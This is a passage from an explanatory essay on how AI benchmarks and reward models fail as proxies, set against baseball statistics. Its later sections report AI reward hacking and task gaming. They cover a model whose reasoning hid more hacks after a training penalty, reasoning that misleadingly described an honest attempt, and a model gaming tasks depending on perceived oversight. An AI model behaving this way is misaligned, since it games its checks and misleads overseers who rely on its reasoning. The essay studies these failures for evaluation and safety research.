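The second fault is that models had seen some of the answers. The tasks come from public projects whose code many AI developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce fixes or exact wording from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited one task's description and solution when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which software version had introduced that parameter.

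OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Flawed tests lower scores, which may partly offset the gain from leaked answers.

Scores had also begun to level off, with the best rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could reach without guessing or having memorized what the flawed tests required.

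OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers identified 249. If the 200 were all impossible to pass, no model could score above 72.6%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

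### What the baseball checks would have caught

Lindsey valued each play by what followed it. The equivalent for a coding benchmark is to have people judge individual patches, which would have exposed the flawed tests and is close to what METR and OpenAI eventually did. The flaws could easily have gone unnoticed if researchers had only correlated models' scores with their results in real work, as analysts correlated teams' batting averages with runs. Every model loses the same point on a test that no correct patch can pass, so neither the ranking nor the correlation changes.

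Leaked answers are harder to catch because baseball has no real equivalent. A single helps the team however the batter came to hit it, but a memorized patch is no evidence that a model can fix the next fault. Leaks would weaken a benchmark's correlation with real work if some models had seen more answers than others, but might not change it if all had seen about the same number. Comparing models' scores on old and newly written tasks is a more direct check, and researchers used it to find probable contamination in GSM8K.

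The leveling off would have been the easiest to spot, since it only requires looking at how far apart the scores are. When the leading models have similar scores, those scores can't account for much of the difference in their work. Similar batting averages may also be part of the reason batting average tracked runs less closely after 2000.

### Programmers who worked more slowly with AI

Merge decisions show whether code is good enough to use, but not whether AI saves anyone time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), also from METR, reports the best-known trial of whether it does. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When they used AI, most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7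 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

The programmers defined their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. This avoids a common error in trials that count lines of code or pull requests, which can make AI look productive if it writes longer code or programmers split their work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

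Leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at the time, according to METR. The two results are compatible, because an expert has to check a model's work and redo it when it's wrong. Suppose a fix takes 60 minutes by hand, while briefing the model and checking its patch takes 20. If half the patches are usable, trying the model first takes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes on average. If maintainers would reject half of those usable patches, only a quarter remain and the average rises to 65 minutes, which is slower than working by hand.

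The trial was small, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so chance is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Inexperience may have contributed, since only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The setting probably mattered too. Becker and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment that found a 56% speed-up, but its task was to write a very basic web server, which is much easier for a model than changing a large project its programmers know well.

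These results are for models that have been out of date for more than a year. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
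| Late 2025, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither is clearly different from zero. They probably understate the savings, because the trial was losing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks programmers were gaining more from AI by early 2026, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

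Asking programmers directly avoids this problem, but their estimates may be wrong. In a survey METR published in May 2026, respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong programmers' estimates had been in the 2025 trial. Much of the research has the same weakness. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found that 26 used surveys and 12 used experiments.

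### Comparing one model with another

Trials that compare people with and without AI can't show whether a higher benchmark score brings better results, because that requires giving similar people different models. In June 2026 a US export order accidentally created such a comparison when it made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

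Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and compared changes in their results with changes among 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. With Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (margin of error −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points, also within the margin of error.

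The title is stronger than this evidence supports. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, programmers had merged 95% of their own, usually without anyone else's approval. The merge rate, rather than the benchmark, was also close to its ceiling. Fable 5's users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged before its release, so even a perfect model could have added only about seven percentage points.

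The number of pull requests merged has more room to rise. Programmers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with a margin of error from −4.9% to +10.2%. That makes a large immediate jump unlikely, but Hua looked only at the week after each upgrade, and a count doesn't reflect how hard the work was.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a much bigger difference in a pilot experiment. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

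The pilot and Hua's study don't necessarily conflict. The pilot compared Fable 5 with an older model on a single task whose result is easy to measure and improve. Hua studied everyday work, much of which the weaker model may already have done well enough. A higher benchmark score could therefore matter a lot for hard tasks and very little for routine ones.

METR also examined whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Because the estimate relies on benchmarks, it can't independently show that benchmarks track useful work. METR's *Independent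 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A model can also lead the rankings without being good enough for a particular job. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that top its index of general capability.

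### Novices in a biology laboratory

Companies and governments use written biology tests to help judge whether AI could enable untrained people to do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

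In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based tests instead, with many of the same models. The table shows results from two of these tests beside the laboratory results.

| | Novices with AI | Novices without AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
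| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | – |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | – |

On both written tests, novices with AI did better than experts without it. In the laboratory, four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Hong and his co-authors had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far above the actual rates. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers also saw signs of some benefit. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

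But the trial was large enough to show that AI probably didn't help as much in the laboratory as it did on the written tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, across all their tests, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%. If AI had helped as much in the laboratory, about 17 people using it would have completed the core tasks, but only four did.

The novices may have had difficulty getting the best out of the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. This difficulty can't fully explain the gap, though, because the novices in the table also had it on the written tests and still gained a great deal from AI. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, but those who used the models more were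 not clearly better at growing cells.

A stronger explanation is that the written tests leave out much of what laboratory work requires. Experts write the questions in technical language and supply the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice what's going wrong and know what to ask. Participants also had to learn physical skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, so the AI group was no more likely to choose correctly, even though it requested materials sooner. The tests may measure knowledge of biology but still poorly predict what a novice can do with it.

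Newer models may help more. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 52% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 21.1%. But the best models of 2025 also outscored most experts on that test, and they didn't provide a large benefit in the laboratory. Testing whether current models do better would take another laboratory trial, with more participants or easier tasks so that more than a handful of people finish.

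## What happens when an AI system is trained on the proxy

A score can also stop measuring good work because developers train a model to raise it. Most chatbots are partly trained this way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes many answers to each question, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that a reward model scores highly.

Developers first have to pick a reward model, usually by its accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that people or a trusted judge prefer.

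### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

The surest way to judge a reward model is to train a language model with it and see how good the result is, but this is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues did this for nine reward models, using each to train a separate copy of the same small Llama model (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the more helpful one (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). The votes determine each model's rating.

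Over 12,190 votes, the ratings correlated at .77 with the reward models' accuracy on earlier Arena votes. This correlation is encouraging but imprecise, because with nine reward models the true figure could be anywhere from about .2 to .95. The .77 is probably also a little too high, because Frick and his co-authors tried a dozen measures on the same nine models and accuracy was the best predictor.

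RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and his co-authors had chosen the reward models for their high RewardBench scores, so those scores fell within a narrow range.

The Llama model had a rating of 1178 before it was trained with the reward models. Training with five of them raised the rating, by up to 38 points, and training with four lowered it slightly, though within the margin of error. A 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced a rating of 1204, while a 20-billion-parameter one produced only 1173, even though the larger model had been more accurate on questions with checkable answers (63% against 60%).

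Later findings differ on how much accuracy matters, partly because the studies used the reward models differently. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Across 113 reward models, the score on their new accuracy test correlated at .87 with the quality of the answers picked.

They then used 17 of the reward models to train language models, and the test was much less informative. It could identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different family of models than the language model being trained.

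A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer, because picking depends only on which answer scores highest. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

### How an accurate reward model can slow training

Suppose a language model writes three answers to a question equally often. Answer A is the best and C is the worst. In a simplified version of the usual training method, the push toward an answer is:

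push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

| | A | B | C | Average | Push toward A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward model | .52 | .50 | .48 | .50 | .007 |
| Less accurate reward model | .90 | .20 | .40 | .50 | .133 |

The second reward model wrongly puts C above B, but it pushes the language model toward the best answer 20 times as hard. Multiplying the first model's scores by 20 would fix this example. But in practice, a reward model may give widely spread scores to answers the language model almost never writes and nearly equal scores to the ones it does write, so putting all reward models on the same scale doesn't remove the problem.

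In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the less the scores of a language model's own answers vary, the longer training must take to achieve a given improvement. They call this spread the reward variance. In their formula, dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum training time ten times as long.

The test used one strong reward model as the "true" judge of quality and five others trained to imitate it on different mixtures of answers. A sixth kept the true judge's ranking but moved its scores closer together. The table shows four of the six.

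| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers in a standard dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model's own answers | .660 | .630 | .630 |
| Trained on an even mixture | .640 | .758 | .555 |
| Trained on the standard dataset | .587 | .762 | .314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 1.000 | 1.000 | .111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the proxies even worked better than the true reward. After one pass through the training questions, the improvement in true quality correlated at .83 with reward variance, and at −.28 and −.51 with the two kinds of accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at .94.

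The negative correlations don't show that accuracy does harm. Six reward models are too few to distinguish a correlation of −.51 from zero, and one of the six was artificial. Without it, accuracy on the language model's own answers ranks the other five in the same order as reward variance does. Razin and his co-authors also note that the relationship can be positive with other reward models.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, training on the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own scores, but true quality did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained.

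### Errors that help and credit that hurts

Standard accuracy counts all ranking errors as equally bad, much as batting average counts all hits as equally good. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors make no difference to training and others speed it up.

Suppose a question has one excellent answer, worth 1, and one mediocre answer, worth .8, and every other answer is worth −1. The language model writes the excellent answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average score is −.62, so the push toward the excellent answer is .01 × 1.62, or .016, and the push toward the mediocre one is .20 × 1.42, or .284. The mediocre answer gets about 18 times as strong a push and soon crowds out the excellent one. Once the model nearly always writes the mediocre answer, training almost stops, because all its answers score about the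 same.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training pushes the model slightly away from that answer, and the excellent answer becomes more likely. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect when training a small model to follow two instructions at once. If the model was already much better at one of them, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Giving credit only when it followed both could teach it both. In other cases, though, the model learned only when it was given partial credit.

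A developer who gives every answer exactly the score it deserves may still end up with a worse model than less accurate scores would have produced with the same amount of training. This is an important difference from baseball, where a club that pays hitters according to accurate run values is paying for the right things.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. In training runs with 13 reward models and four language models, this version usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below .4, and some were negative. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak relationship between accuracy and the quality of the trained model.

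### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models that had nearly identical accuracy on three standard tests.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
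| Right choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |

Lai and colleagues trained a language model with Qwen3-14B in one run and RRM-32B in another, and the reward rose steadily in both. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of coding, science and other skills, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on them.

They give an example of what may have gone wrong. A user says a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. A reward model that scores the kind answer higher because of its bullet points still ranks the two correctly, but a language model trained on its scores may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

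Two reward models can differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that unsound reasons caused the decline. The measure of soundness also relies heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. But when Lai and colleagues trained reward models to give sound reasons as well as right choices, the language models trained with them improved in all the areas tested. For a 14-billion-parameter reward model, the new training cut the share of right choices made for unsound reasons from 46.9% to 29.2% on HelpSteer3. Accuracy rose by less than a point, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement.

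### The true score peaks and falls

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this kind of failure develops during training, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They optimized language models against the smaller models and tracked the scores given by both kinds of reward model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

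Gao and his co-authors plotted the scores against *d*, a measure of how far the language model had moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers.) Two simple formulas fitted the gain in true score:

- Picking the best of several answers: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

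Here α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the imitation's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = .25, the first formula gives a gain of .75 at a distance of 1, a peak of 1.00 at 2, .75 at 3 and zero at 4. The peak doesn't show in the imitation's score, so a developer who watches only that score will train past it.

Later experiments showed the same problem in other settings. When Frick and his co-authors let reward models choose among up to 32 programs, many chose worse programs as the number of options grew. A larger set is more likely to include a correct program, but also a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Razin and his co-authors found that when they trained a model on a proxy for long enough, the true quality of its output eventually leveled off and sometimes declined.

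A larger reward model can help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics exam was about 3% higher, but coding scores hardly changed. Gao and his co-authors had also found that larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimization.

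Another common remedy is to penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, this did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from that point, so it worked much like stopping training early. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a model trained with the penalty still learned to cheat on its tasks, with the side effect that its written reasoning misleadingly described an honest attempt. But the model behaved worse in other situations when it was trained without the penalty.

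Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. That requires a measure of true quality that isn't used in training, such as fresh human judgments.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it becomes a target. Baseball shows some of them much more clearly than others.

The regressional form comes from noise. Whoever has the highest score is usually both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't last. In the FanGraphs sample of regular players, batting average correlated at only .44 from one season to the next, so we would expect a hitter 50 points above the league average to finish about 22 points above it the following year. On-base percentage correlated at .61, so he would keep about 30 of the 50 points. A club that signs batting champions will usually be disappointed,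 even if no one has gamed the statistic.

The extremal form occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. OPS is about right for most teams, but it can be off by several runs a season for a hitter with an exceptional number of walks. Over-optimization is largely this kind of failure, because training moves a language model toward answers unlike any in the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

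In the causal form, a measure correlates with an outcome but does not cause it. The regression that valued a sacrifice fly at .73 runs is an example, because most of the credit belonged to whoever had put a runner on third base. A club that told its batters to hit more fly balls would gain much less than .73 runs each time. There is no sign that any club made this mistake, but a club that relied on a simple correlation with runs would have had reason to.

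In the adversarial form, people exploit the measure to serve their own goals. A batter who wants a better contract could try to raise his OPS at his team's expense, but the league's scoring records offer little evidence that many do.

Old records reveal some of these failures better than others. Comparing one season with the next shows how much of a score is luck, and Lindsey's method guards against causal errors. But old records can't show what happens at extremes nobody has reached, or how people will respond to a new reward.

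### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without properly doing the task. The written reasoning is therefore another proxy, useful as long as the shortcuts a model takes tend to show up in it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe what happened when Google accidentally put pressure on this proxy. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

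| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So hacking-related words fell much more than openly discussed hacks did, perhaps because the model discussed those hacks more briefly.

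Google also had a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and the number of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This is strong evidence that the penalty caused the decline, and baseball's history mostly lacks before-and-after comparisons of this kind. But it was one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere.

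The penalty for mentioning shortcuts is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Mentioning a shortcut is a sign of taking one, but the model could stop mentioning shortcuts and still take them.

### Reporting the best of ten

Developers can also raise a score without further training by making several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test multiple versions privately and disclose only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matchups.

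Selection alone can inflate a score. If a true .250 hitter played ten seasons of 500 at-bats and submitted only the best, his reported batting average would be about .280.

The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed the simulation in 2025. They argued that a developer's highest-scoring version may really be better than its others, and that new votes after release correct an initial score that was too high by luck.

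In Frick and his co-authors' ratings, models had about 2,000 votes each and a margin of error of about 10 points. If a developer submitted ten identical models that got that many votes each, the highest of their ratings would exceed their true rating by only about 8 points on average. Luck alone would produce an average gain of 100 points only if each version got about a dozen votes. So the operators are probably right that large gains mostly reflect real differences in what voters like, at least when versions get many votes.

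A version that voters like more may not be more capable. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. A developer that tests ten versions has more chances to discover these preferences than one that tests a single version, so the ranking partly reflects how many attempts each developer had. Since August 2024, the operators have published ratings adjusted for style, which reduce the reward for features such as length, but only for features someone has thought to measure. Publishing the results of every private test would let readers judge the effects that the adjustment misses.

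### Why hitters can't do what models do

A club choosing hitters is much like a developer choosing among finished versions of a model. Luck or a poor statistic can mislead the club, but it can only choose from players who already exist. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself, repeatedly moving it toward whatever scores well.

A hitter can't easily raise his OPS without helping his team score, because OPS counts things that bring in runs. A reward model, by contrast, estimates from the text of an answer alone whether people would like it. Good answers may be long, confident and bulleted, but a language model can add any of these features to a bad answer.

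A language model can also try far more things than a hitter can. Frick and his co-authors used each reward model to score 128,000 answers, and a regular hitter would need more than 200 seasons to bat that many times. A pitcher will also change tactics if a hitter's trick starts to work, whereas a reward model usually stays the same throughout a training run, so a trick that works once will keep working.

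Hitters know they are supposed to help their team win, and managers can bench a player who obviously isn't trying to. Language models are also given instructions, but training on rewards can make them less likely to follow them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model, during training to improve its abilities, increasingly followed hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions. *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Such a model may behave well in a carefully supervised test and worse in ordinary use.

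Some AI training uses rewards that are closer to runs than to batting average. A model can earn a reward when its program passes tests or its answer to a mathematics problem matches a known result. Shang and colleagues point out that these checks are also imperfect, because tests of code are incomplete and faulty steps can lead to a right final answer. A formal proof checker leaves much less room for tricks, since it verifies every step. A model can still earn the reward without doing what was wanted if someone has translated the problem into formal language incorrectly, but a person can find that mistake by reading the formal statement, without checking the proof.
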